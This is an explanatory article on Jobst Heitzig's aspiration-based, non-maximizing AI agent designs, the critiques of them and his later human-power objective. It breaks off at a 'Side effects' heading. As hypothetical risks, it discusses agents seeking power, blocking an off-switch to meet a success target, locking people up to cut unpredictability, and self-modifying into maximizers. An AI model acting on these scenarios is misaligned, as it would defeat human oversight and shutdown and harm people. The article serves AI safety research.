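# Criticisms and open problems of Jobst Heitzig's aspiration-based AI agents

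## Heitzig's case for agents that do not maximize

Jobst Heitzig is a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Since 2023 he has led SatisfIA, a research project on the design of AI agents, programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions by themselves. In standard theory, such an agent is a maximizer. Its designers give it an objective function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it searches for the action with the highest expected number. SatisfIA's agents instead get their goals as constraints, which Heitzig calls aspirations, and may behave in any way that meets them.

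Heitzig expects powerful AI of this kind to be less dangerous. Critics, often commenting under his forum posts, have replied that a capable agent with the wrong goal is a threat whether or not it maximizes, that somebody still has to choose the aspirations, and that developers who train neural networks may be unable or unwilling to follow the design. Heitzig has since turned to a related idea, an agent that softly maximizes a measure of human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) presents the latest version.

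### Why no powerful agent should maximize

Heitzig argues that nobody can define welfare, or whatever makes a world good to live in, precisely enough to write it as a formula. Welfare theorists have tried for centuries to define it and still disagree, and ordinary people disagree even more. Even someone who found the right formula would have to make it computable and then verify that the agent follows it, which may be infeasible for such a complicated function.

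Heitzig argues that a powerful agent can produce a world with very little welfare if it optimizes for an objective that is not almost perfectly aligned with welfare. He expects highly capable agents soon enough, and they could become powerful because people give them power or because they are able to take it. It is not clear that anyone can prevent this, or that everyone would want to. Designers therefore cannot count on the objective being correct or the agent being weak, but they can still change whether the agent maximizes. Heitzig concludes that no powerful agent should optimize for any objective.

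Heitzig calls not maximizing necessary for safety but not sufficient. An agent that optimizes nothing can still do a lot of harm if it is powerful and misaligned, so he also demands that no agent, human or artificial, acquire too much power.

As a working hypothesis, SatisfIA rules out maximizing any function of the world's state or history. The agent may still optimize certain properties of its own policy (its rule for choosing actions), such as the policy's randomness. An agent counts as a maximizer only if its decision algorithm takes an objective function and searches for the action that scores highest.

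Heitzig's case depends heavily on the premise that a slightly wrong objective can do great harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) introduced the standard model of how this happens. In the model, people care about many features of the world, the agent maximizes a proxy that covers only some of them, and resources are limited. As long as any omitted feature is above its lowest possible value, the agent can reduce it and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy covers. Every omitted feature is therefore at its lowest possible value when the proxy is at its maximum.

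How much harm an agent does by maximizing a proxy that omits something valuable depends on how low the omitted feature can fall and on how good the world was to begin with. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, but the agent maximizes happiness alone. Given the example's resources, the agent ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 units of each, but a small improvement if it started with 2 of each. Neth proves that the world must eventually become worse than it is today if some omitted feature matters so much that any attainable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one, a condition he finds plausible. The proof doesn't establish how soon this would happen, which is a real limitation.

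An objective can be wrong even if it leaves nothing out. Heitzig's team simulated an agent that knows every good a household values but misjudges how much each is worth, and compared the agent's ranking of possible budgets with the true one. With moderate errors, the budget that the agent ranked highest was also the best choice on average. When the team tripled the spread of the errors, true value rose with the agent's ranking up to about the 95th percentile and then fell sharply, so a household would have done better with the 95th-percentile budget than with the top one. As the team understands it, an agent that knew exactly how unreliable its estimates were would avoid this effect.

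This seems to narrow the premise to large errors, outright omissions and agents overconfident in their estimates. Heitzig thinks welfare resists formalization, which would make all of these likely. Someone who thinks an AI system could learn human values with modest, well-understood error has much less reason to give up maximizing.

### What an aspiration looks like

Heitzig's usual illustration, from the call for collaborators *SatisfIA*, is an AI butler that makes tea. It must prepare 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, in at most 10 minutes, using at most $1 worth of resources, with at least a 95% probability of success. A maximizing butler would have to make as much tea as possible, as fast and cheaply as possible, with the highest possible probability of success.

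The SatisfIA project calls volume, temperature, time and cost "evaluation metrics", meaning quantities that are relevant to the task but that nobody needs to want more of. Its website gives a climate example, in which the agent should keep global warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP.

Heitzig wants the required probability of success, here 95%, to be well below 100% so that fulfilling the aspiration does not itself become an optimization problem. A butler that had to make success as certain as it could would never finish, because it could always take another precaution, such as a spare kettle or a lock on the kitchen door.

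Two older ideas come close to this. A satisficer, introduced by the economist Herbert Simon in 1956, accepts any option that scores at least some threshold. More is still better under its objective, and nothing stops it from overshooting. In *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* (2023), Clément Dumas, a former intern of Heitzig's, quotes the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a satisficer that can modify itself can very easily clear its threshold by becoming a maximizer. An agent that should harvest ten apples on average, rather than at least ten, gains nothing from becoming one.

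A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top few percent. Heitzig worries that choosing at random among good-enough policies may be computationally intractable over many time steps, and that unsafe ways to reach a goal may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. His design keeps some randomness but also selects for safety.

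### How the agent chooses its actions

SatisfIA's agent has two separate parts. A world model predicts what each action would lead to, and a decision algorithm uses the predictions and the aspiration to choose an action. Programmers write the decision algorithm by hand instead of letting it emerge from training, because Heitzig wants its properties to be known in advance and, ideally, provable. This rules out an agent that is one large neural network. It is also why the project studies planning with a finished world model first and postpones learning. Heitzig switched to this order after early experiments with learning agents ran into trouble.

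The simplest kind of aspiration is for the expected total of one metric over the whole task to equal a given number. The agent first works backwards from the final states to calculate the feasible range of every state, from the lowest to the highest expected total it could still bring about from there. A maximizer would get the top of the range and a minimizer the bottom, so the agent does compute what a maximizer would do, but only to find the limits.

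An agent can meet any feasible target on average by tossing a suitably weighted coin once and then either maximizing or minimizing until the end. Heitzig and his co-authors point out that an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial global mean temperature might in this way choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, even though the expected temperature would match the target exactly. An aspiration about an expected value therefore does not make an agent safe by itself, and the safety has to come from how the agent fulfils it.

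At each step, the agent assigns every available action a target to pursue after taking it. This is the agent's current target or, if that lies outside the action's feasible range, the nearest number within the range. The agent then picks two candidate actions, one with a target at or below the current target and one with a target at or above it, and randomizes between them with the probability that makes their average target equal the current one. After acting, it sets a new target for the state it has reached. The project calls this updating aspiration propagation.

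The updating is more complicated than it looks. Suppose the target is 5, and the chosen action leaves the metric unchanged for now but leads with equal probability to state A or state B. The agent can still reach any expected total between 0 and 4 from A, and any between 4 and 16 from B. The action's range is the average of these, 2 to 10, which includes 5, so the goal is feasible.

Suppose the agent simply keeps 5 as its target. In B it gets 5. In A it can get at most 4, so the average is 4.5 and the agent has missed its goal. Heitzig's rule preserves the relative position of the target instead:

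$$\lambda = \frac{5-2}{10-2} = \frac{3}{8}, \qquad \text{target in A} = 0 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 4 = 1.5, \qquad \text{target in B} = 4 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 12 = 8.5$$

The two new targets average 5, and each lies within its state's range. This works in general because each end of the action's range is the average of the corresponding ends of the later ranges, plus any change in the metric along the way. Targets 3/8 of the way up each later range therefore average out, with that change included, to the point 3/8 of the way up the action's range.

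Rescaling keeps the agent away from the extremes, but it makes the results more variable. The agent's expected total is now 1.5 or 8.5, depending on luck, and neither is close to 5. Targets of 4 in A and 6 in B would also average 5, with far less spread. But 4 is the top of A's range, so the agent would have to maximize to reach it.

### What the safety criteria have to do

Nothing so far determines which two candidate actions the agent picks, and Heitzig regards this freedom as the main advantage of aspirations. A maximization goal typically leaves one best policy or a few equivalent ones, whereas a great many policies can meet a moderate target, and even more can if the target is an interval. The agent can then choose among them using safety criteria, formal measures that do not depend on a full account of human values. One proposed criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how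 unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state, whether deliberately or by malfunctioning. Another is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

Good criteria are hard to find, as the team's own toy example shows. An agent can harvest or eat up to six apples a day and should end the week with fourteen. If it minimizes a penalty for targets near the edge of the feasible range, it harvests six apples, six more, then two, and does nothing for the rest of the week. If it minimizes a penalty for large daily changes, it does nothing for four days and then has to harvest two, six and six. Both penalties led to the extreme actions that the team had designed them to prevent. The team attributes this failure to the penalties being based on only one step ahead. Disordering potential takes the whole remaining future into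 account.

The team also does not want the agent to strictly minimize any safety criterion, because a combined safety score that leaves something out would be another misspecified objective. Instead, the agent should draw its candidate actions at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, where $L$ is the action's safety loss and a small $\beta$ keeps the choice fairly random. This is sensible, but it reintroduces a soft preference over what happens to the world, and the agent's safety depends on that preference and the randomness.

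### The guarantee for several metrics

The butler has to meet several constraints at once. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the algorithm to such tasks. Heitzig is one of the paper's four authors, and a slightly corrected version appeared in February 2025. The aspiration is now a convex set of acceptable combinations, so any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. For example, an order for ten pieces of fruit costing at most ten euros in total allows every mix of apples and oranges that meets both conditions.

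With $d$ metrics, the feasible range is a many-sided body in $d$ dimensions, which can be too complicated to compute with. The algorithm therefore uses a simpler shape inside it, whose corners are the expected totals of $d+1$ reference policies that the algorithm selects. This shape is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. The agent rescales by mapping the corners of one shape to those of the next, and it shifts and shrinks its aspiration set until it fits.

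Dima and colleagues prove that an agent following this procedure will bring the expected totals of all its metrics into the aspiration set. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that no state recurs, and that the agent always observes its current state and knows the true probability of every transition. The aspiration must be feasible, and the reference policies must be chosen so that their shape overlaps with it. The shapes must also not be flat, but they almost never are when there are enough actions with varied consequences.

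The algorithm needs little computation by the standards of planning. Preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. After that, the time per decision does not depend on the number of states, and for the simplest aspiration sets it grows with the number of actions times $d^4$. The paper gives no proven bound for the search for suitable reference policies, but experiments in small random environments suggest that the number of search rounds grows in proportion to $d$, and the authors conjecture that this holds more widely. Even so, scaling in proportion to the number of states helps little outside toy problems, because that number multiplies with every new variable in the world model.

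The guarantee also concerns averages. A butler whose only aspiration is 125 ml of tea on average could make none on half of all days and 250 ml on the others. To fix this, Dima and colleagues add a metric that equals 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it is not. Its expected total is the probability of success, so the butler's 95% becomes an ordinary constraint that the theorem covers. Unless the metrics also include what happens to the rest of the kitchen, that depends entirely on the safety criteria, for which there is no comparable theorem.

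## The objection that not maximizing does not remove the danger

### Whether every coherent agent maximizes something

In *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, Heitzig's project set out to do without "the very concept of a utility function", another name for an objective function. A commenter, Yonatan, doubted that this makes sense, because some utility function can describe the goal of any agent that refuses to lose something for nothing by trading in circles. Yonatan, who got the argument from videos by the AI safety educator Robert Miles, thought people should therefore ask which function the agent is maximizing.

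The argument relies on coherence theorems. In the classical one, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents this theorem to mathematicians.

Heitzig answered that an agent can be describable as a maximizer without choosing its actions by maximizing. Take any deterministic program $P$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $y$, and define

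$$f(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = P(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The output of the program $P$ always maximizes $f$, so even a thermostat is a "maximizer" in this sense. But nobody can write down $f$ without first knowing what $P$ does, and $P$ never uses $f$ to decide anything. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if the utility function may depend on the whole history of actions.

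Heitzig is right about this, but his distinction doesn't determine how dangerous an agent is. A program that behaves exactly like a paperclip maximizer is just as harmful, however it picks its actions. It seems more useful to ask whether the agent acts as if it were maximizing some simple function of outcomes, such as the number of paperclips.

Some aspirations cannot be expressed as maximizing expected utility. Suppose an agent should harvest five apples on average but can only harvest none or ten. It will toss a fair coin to decide, and it prefers this to getting either result for certain. No utility function over apples produces this preference, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the two options' utilities and cannot be higher than both. The agent violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom.

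An agent that still aimed for five apples on average after winning ten could be exploited, because it would pay a small fee to toss again. Heitzig's agent would not pay, because aspiration propagation has by then raised its target to ten. At least in this case, an agent can avoid a circular trade without maximizing any function of the outcome.

A stronger version of the objection is that circumstances will push capable agents towards maximizing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that rationality does not require coherence and that coherence may not be worth the effort. For a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute in a reasonable time the choices that the coherence axioms require. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers agents with absolute constraints, such as a ban on taking too great a risk of killing someone. Coherence arguments suggest that these agents will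 learn to drop the constraint once it reduces their reward. *Absolutist AI* answers that they will keep it if the reward function itself punishes such risks.

This pressure comes from training, so hand-written decision algorithms like Heitzig's are less exposed to it. Coherence also does not make an AI system safe, since, as Neth points out, a system that obeys all the axioms could still kill everyone. The theorems give little reason to think that non-maximizing agents are impossible or that they are safe.

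### Wrong goals with an upper limit

A commenter named Seth wrote under the same post that "Optimization/maximization is a red herring". Seth sees the core problem as any highly competent agent whose goals differ from ours. Seth argues that a world made up of 10% paperclips and 90% other things people don't care about is no better than the world a true paperclip maximizer would leave.

Heitzig replied that people might survive if an agent turned 10% of the world into paperclips, but not if it converted all of it. That is true, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because Seth had assumed that the other 90% was worthless too. Heitzig needs a reason to expect that an agent with a limited goal will leave the rest of the world alone.

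Seth expected the opposite because power and resources help with almost any final goal, limited or not, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An agent that wants a billion paperclips might eliminate humanity to improve its odds of getting them. Heitzig agreed that power would help a non-maximizing agent too, but he had not yet seen a formal argument that such an agent is just as likely to seek power as a maximizing one.

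The two moved closer to agreement. Seth accepted that not maximizing improves the odds, and said that the billion-paperclip agent might find that its best chance was simply to improve the paperclip business. But Seth did not want to "play odds with the future of humanity". *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* raises a similar concern about AI systems whose unintended goals take few resources to satisfy. Satisfying those goals may help for a while, but there is still a high risk that such systems take control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity.

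Under another post, a critic objected that an agent ordered to make a few trillion paperclips might remove the people who could stop it. Heitzig wanted the system to refuse such an order because filling it would probably interfere with other people's goals. He also suggested having a human jury approve the plans of the most powerful systems. This may well be sensible, but it implies that limiting the goal is not enough.

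### What the models of proxy failure show

A commenter named Will proposed keeping maximization but making it milder. The reward function would combine conflicting goals and give each diminishing returns, so that the agent balances them. Heitzig objected that designers may fail to anticipate a side effect, and cited a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In that model, a maximizer sacrifices whatever its proxy objective omits.

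Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community matter equally. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so each further increase in one requires giving up more of the others. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

If zero is the lowest possible amount, a maximizer ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. This is the kind of balance Will wanted, but only between the goals the designers wrote down. True value is about 14.1, whereas 5 units of each of the four would have given 20. Diminishing returns don't help, because the theorem holds for every continuous proxy that keeps increasing, however slowly. Will had said that the proposal must cover every dimension of the agent's utility function.

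Heitzig suggested giving the agent a target of, say, 6 instead, and expected much higher true value. Suppose this means revenue and engagement must add up to 6. With 3 units of each, enough resources remain for about 6.4 units each of diversity and well-being, and true value is 18.8. But the agent could also meet the target while letting diversity and well-being fall to zero. True value would then be 6, less than the maximizer achieves. A limited goal removes the pressure to sacrifice values the designers forgot, but it gives the agent no reason to protect them.

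Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the maximizer's damage can be arbitrarily large if an omitted feature can fall low enough and if, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Neth objects that the second condition excludes every utility function with a lowest value, even though maximizing a proxy can obviously do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

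Heitzig's team added two models of its own in July 2024. In the household model, the team showed that the loss from misjudging the relative values of goods is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, here the true values and the agent's estimates. Nearly ignoring a good therefore causes far more loss than slightly misjudging its value. If two goods are equally valuable but the agent thinks that one accounts for 40% of the total value, the loss is about 0.02 (with total value set to 1). The loss is about 1.6 if the agent thinks the share is 1%, and it grows without limit as the estimated share approaches zero.

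In the second model, a person who cares about five quantities ranks 20 randomly drawn states of the world, with small errors. To infer what the person wants, the agent fits a utility function to this ranking, then uses it to rank 1,000 new states. In about a quarter of 100 simulations, the agent's top choice was actually among the 200 worst states for the person. The team called this worse than random, since a random pick would land there only 20% of the time, but with 100 simulations a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance. The agent's top choice was also among the 100 best states in about a quarter of the simulations, against 10% for a random pick, a difference too large for chance. The model mainly shows that maximizing a badly learned utility function is a gamble with a substantial chance of a very bad result.

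A designer could respond to these models without giving up maximization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend letting people update the proxy as the agent works, or having the agent keep the features that the proxy omits unchanged. Neth considers stopping the agent as soon as things get worse, which requires people to notice in time and the agent to let them switch it off. An aspiration has the advantage of including the stopping point in the goal from the start, but somebody has to choose that point without knowing where the proxy will begin to fail.

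### Power-seeking without maximizing

The formal argument that Heitzig asked Seth for exists in part. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Turner then argued that the result has little to do with optimality.

Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to outcome X, or stay on and bring about either Y or Z. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes. X is worth most in two of the six, so a maximizer stays on in the other four. A satisficer instead picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 2. In four of the six cases, X and one other outcome qualify, and the satisficer stays on with probability 1/2. In the other two, only Y and Z qualify, so it always stays on. Averaged over all six cases, its probability of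 staying on is 2/3, the same as the maximizer's.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that a tendency to seek power follows if an agent's way of making decisions is "retargetable", meaning roughly that a change in the goal can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. Many ways of making decisions meet this condition. Turner has also claimed that the tendency affects every decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of plans. One of his examples is an agent that accepts a plan only if its expected utility is exactly 1, which looks very much like an aspiration.

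Heitzig did not see a formal proof of this last claim, and suspected that it assumes an agent that chooses uniformly at random from some set of policies, which his does not. But Turner had stated a theorem for such agents that also covers maximizers, which do not choose at random in this way. Heitzig's reply still works, though for a slightly different reason. A rule that depends only on expected utility must treat all plans with the same expected utility alike, and a moderate target leaves many such plans. SatisfIA's agents choose among them using safety criteria that depend on other properties of the plans, so the theorem does not apply. Turner himself listed a built-in bias towards options that need little power as a way to avoid the problem, and gave imitation as an example. The project's idea of staying close to a default policy learned from people is similar.

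Some philosophers doubt that Turner's counting shows much even about maximizers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearranged versions of that goal. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, the existence of many other possible crimes does not make that preference a matter of luck. Thorstad also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. By Turner's counting, entering Dreamland would then be the better choice for most goals. Either the danger is easy to fix, or the number of reachable states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

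Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may have little predictive value, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the agents that most worry Heitzig and his critics.

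Nobody has proved whether an aspiration-based agent with safety criteria seeks power as readily as a maximizer. The answer depends almost entirely on the criteria.

### Whether disordering potential does the work

Disordering potential, or how unpredictable the agent could make the future, is the criterion that the project has worked out most fully. Dima and colleagues express it as an entropy, which the agent can calculate for each state $s$ by working backwards from the end of the task, where it is zero:

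$$H(s) = \log \sum_a e^{H(s,a)}, \qquad H(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[-\log P(s' \mid s,a) + H(s')\right]$$

Here $a$ runs over the available actions and $s'$ over the states that may follow. If nothing happens by chance, $e^{H(s)}$ is the number of different action sequences the agent could still carry out. The criterion therefore penalizes nearly the same thing that most goals favour, according to Turner's argument.

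In the switch-off example, being off leaves one sequence and staying on leaves two. Suppose both options are compatible with the aspiration and the agent draws a candidate action with probability proportional to $e^{-H}$. Switching off then has weight 1 and staying on has weight 1/2, so the agent switches off with probability 2/3, whereas the satisficer tends to stay on.

Outside such examples, the number of possible futures can be a bad measure of power. A butler that can lay out ten different spoons in any order has 3,628,800 possible sequences, while one that can only decide whether to cut off a hospital's electricity has two, so this measure would rate the second butler as much safer. It would also rate Dreamland as very dangerous. The result depends on which differences the world model includes, and designers would need some idea of what matters to people to choose them.

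More seriously, the formula also counts unpredictability caused by other people. People who move freely make the future harder to predict, so an agent could lower its disordering potential by locking them up permanently. Other criteria might prevent this, but disordering potential would count in favour of locking them up.

Dima and colleagues relate the measure mainly to "fail safety", meaning limits on what a malfunctioning agent could do, and only loosely to power-seeking. Heitzig has said that the team was also investigating more direct measures of an agent's power, such as how many states it can reach. Exact counts may be intractable in large environments, but he thought approximations might be good enough. Heitzig's answer to Turner's theorem will not resolve the danger the theorem describes until one of these measures has worked in a realistic environment.

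### Maximizing by another route

An agent with a limited goal could still maximize its chance of reaching that goal. Heitzig understands Miles's videos to treat satisficing this way, and Seth's billion-paperclip agent might attack humanity for the same reason. Heitzig responds by building a margin for failure into the aspiration, such as the butler's 5%. Dima and colleagues similarly require only that the probability of undesired events stay below some limit above zero.

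The margin helps only if the agent can reach the required probability by acceptable means. Suppose people switch the tea-making butler off before it has finished on 10% of days, and the butler never fails otherwise. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 90% of the time. To reach 95%, it has to block the switch at least half the time. An aspiration of 85% would give it no reason to block the switch. The user therefore has to know roughly what a well-behaved agent could achieve before choosing an aspiration.

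Another commenter suspected that an agent that keeps improving its results is still optimizing. Heitzig replied that a series of improvements need not lead to a maximum. If two agents keep outdoing each other, first by 1/2, then by 1/4, then by 1/8, and so on, their scores will never rise by more than 1 in total, even if far higher scores are possible. This is correct, but it depends on the steps shrinking, and there is no such limit if each agent always tries to win by a full point.

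Even when the user asks for "at least" a certain amount, SatisfIA's algorithm gives some protection against Armstrong's scenario, in which a satisficer turns itself into a maximizer. Dima and colleagues point out that the agent's updates shift and shrink the range of acceptable totals, so the upper end of the range can fall below the maximum in later states. An agent that starts as a satisficer may therefore come to reject the maximum.

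That protection lasts only as long as the agent keeps running the algorithm. An exact target gives the agent no reason to become a maximizer, but it doesn't necessarily rule this out. The agent could toss a weighted coin and rewrite itself as a maximizer or a minimizer depending on the result, and its expected total would still equal the target. If the world model includes self-modification, only the safety criteria give the agent a reason not to do this.

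The same is true if the agent gets others to maximize. SatisfIA's definition of a maximizer concerns the agent's own decision algorithm, so a butler would not become a maximizer by ordering its tea from a company that maximizes profit, or by building a second machine that maximizes tea production and switching it off at 125 ml. A ban on causing others to maximize would be hard to write, because almost anything an agent buys comes from someone trying to maximize something.

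## Who sets the aspirations, and the turn to human power

### Choosing the level

An aspiration restrains an agent only if the target lies well inside the feasible range. If an agent can bring about any expected total from 2 to 10 and its target is 10, it has to maximize and loses the freedom to choose a safe policy. No policy can meet a target of 12, so an agent that gets as close as it can will also maximize, even if its user thought the target was modest. Dumas warns in *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning* that an agent with a target slightly below the maximum may still be close enough to maximizing to exploit flaws in the metric.

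Dumas suggests replacing the ends of the feasible range with narrower "safety bounds", such as the totals that two moderate policies would achieve. The agent then meets any target between these bounds and gets as near as they allow to any target outside them, but somebody has to choose the bounds.

An undemanding aspiration wastes value. A commenter under Heitzig's research agenda asked whether a non-maximizing AI would refuse to look for the cheapest flight from London to New York. Heitzig thought the search might be safe if the agent didn't book the result automatically, because the cheapest option could be a one-propeller plane without seat belts that the passenger has to fly. He would rather specify a maximum price, a maximum duration and the necessary safety equipment. The commenter agreed in part and didn't want to wait three days for a program to save five dollars. But with a limit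 of $500, the commenter would be annoyed to get a $499 flight when an equally good one cost $400. Heitzig replied to another part of the comment but didn't address this point.

A limit of $400 would solve the problem, but the user would have to know that such a flight exists. SatisfIA's agent calculates the feasible range before it acts, so it could show the user that range first. Heitzig sometimes uses superlatives himself, as in another of his examples, a job that covers all basic needs and leaves time for as much fun as possible.

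### Gambles that meet the target

Even a sensible target for an average allows gambles, as with the butler that makes no tea on half of all days. If an agent's aspiration is to harvest 5 apples on average, that aspiration gives it no reason to prefer a guaranteed 5 over a fair coin toss between 0 and 10.

Whether the agent gambles sometimes depends on how it updates its target. In an example from *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, an agent can buy at most one apple a day and should have one after two days. If it rescaled its target for every action as well as for every new state, it would toss a coin on both days, and half the time it would end up with either no apples or two. SatisfIA's rule keeps the old target wherever an action allows it, so the agent buys exactly one.

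Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that lead to a low variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is 0 for the certain 5 apples and 25 for the coin toss. The agent can calculate it by working backwards from the end of the task if it knows how it will act later. But the project wants to use such criteria only as soft preferences, which would make the coin toss less likely without ruling it out.

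Separate limits on the probabilities of events are stricter. The user could demand at least a 90% probability of four to six apples and at most a 1% probability of none, and the coin toss fails both conditions. Dima and colleagues allow several such limits at once, even on overlapping events, as long as some policy satisfies them all. If the agent can only harvest nothing or ten apples, no policy can meet these demands, and the user has to change the request. Someone who wants the pre-industrial climate back could limit the probabilities of an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, but such limits only protect against disasters that somebody has thought to list.

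### Who may give the orders

Heitzig assumes that an AI system's goals always come, directly or indirectly, from a task that an authorized person gave it. If so, a conflict between the system's goals and other people's goals is a conflict between people. He told Seth that an AI system that affects people who disagree cannot have goals that match everyone's, and that designers have to accept this.

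That seems right, but it leaves the difficulty to whoever grants the authority. The owner of a cement works is ordinarily entitled to order 500 tonnes a week, and the people who live downwind usually have no right to stop it. The system can't refuse every order that interferes with other people's goals, because almost every order does, so it needs a rule for whose objections count.

Seth's ideal was an AI whose goal is the overlap between human goals. With aspirations, the overlap would be easy to calculate. If one resident wants a building at 18 to 20°C and another wants 19 to 22°C, they can agree on 19 to 20°C. This also works for several metrics, because Dima and colleagues' algorithm requires a convex set and the overlap of convex sets is convex. But if a third resident wants at least 21°C, there is no overlap, and the residents need a rule for settling the disagreement.

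Social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for collective decisions, is one of Heitzig's fields. His agenda includes six "laws of non-optimizing", and the fourth says an agent should do what the stakeholders in its behaviour would collectively decide. The first three take priority. They tell the agent never to optimize, not to cause suffering or other harm, and to prevent other agents from breaking the first two laws. A majority therefore couldn't authorize a maximizer or harm to a minority. Heitzig uses the laws only as a rough guide and doesn't define their terms. But what the laws allow depends heavily on what counts as harm, and people disagree about harm for much the same reasons they disagree about welfare.

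The practical work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Raters compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the language model favour answers with high predicted ratings. When raters disagree, the procedure has to combine their judgements, so it contains a voting rule even if nobody chose one.

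The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers in the order A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A has a majority of first places. But if a first place is worth two points and a second place is worth one, B wins 7 to 6.

Heitzig wants to build a deliberately chosen voting rule into this kind of training, and in April 2024 he described the work as under way. But even a fair vote would only produce a better score for training to maximize, which is hard to reconcile with the first law. He pursued collective choice and non-maximizing agents as parallel lines of research. SatisfIA has built algorithms, with published code, that fulfil an aspiration set by a user, but having the people affected choose it together is still only planned.

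### Measuring human power

Heitzig's later work tries to avoid the question of what people want. He has said little publicly about why he changed direction. In his short Future of Life Institute profile, *Jobst Heitzig*, he writes that "after exploring multi-criterion satisficing" he now works on formalizing human empowerment and disempowerment.

Heitzig and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have designed an agent that needs no task from anyone. They presented the first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised its measure of human power in August 2026. They argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour, so their agent forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It needs a world model and a model of how people would act if they had a given goal. For example, it should be able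 to predict that someone who wanted tea would go to the kitchen, but it doesn't have to predict whether anyone wants tea.

Roughly speaking, a person's power is the number of different goals they could attain, on a logarithmic scale, with extra weight for goals they could attain reliably. A goal is any set of states of the world that someone might want to reach. For each possible goal $g$, the agent estimates $C_h^g(s)$, the probability that person $h$ would attain it from state $s$ if they wanted to, with a deduction for delay. In the 2026 version, the power of $h$ is

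$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. Ignoring delay, a person who can attain any one of four goals for certain has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. If they would succeed only half the time, whichever goal they chose, the sum is $4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$. They then have 0 bits, the same as someone who gets one fixed outcome whatever they do.

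The measure accounts for human error, which leads to some attractive behavior. The agent won't offer people so many options that they choose badly, and it has a reason to confirm its orders. If a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay discounts the result by 1%, one request for confirmation raises the discounted probability of the right result from about 0.89 to 0.96. A second request would lower it slightly, so the agent asks only once.

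To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, it is about −0.09. The agent's objective, long-term human power, combines these values over time and across possible futures, with penalties for periods of low power and for uncertainty.

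In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ so that no gain to another person who already has at least one bit could make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. But this protection can fail when two other people gain. If both start with one bit and end up with more than two, the agent would accept the trade. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would take a $\xi$ of about 33. Someone with one bit more than the least powerful person would then count for less than one eight-billionth as much.

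### The key and the door

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person. The person wants to reach a green square but cannot open the locked door in the way. The robot doesn't know the person's goal and treats every open cell as a possible one. It first learned how the person would move for each possible goal and then learned its own policy by trial and error. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

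The robot learned these steps because an open door lets the person reach many more cells. Nobody rewarded it for the steps themselves. This is encouraging, but the test was easy, because opening the door helps with almost any goal and, with only one person, there was no conflict over who should gain power.

### Side effects

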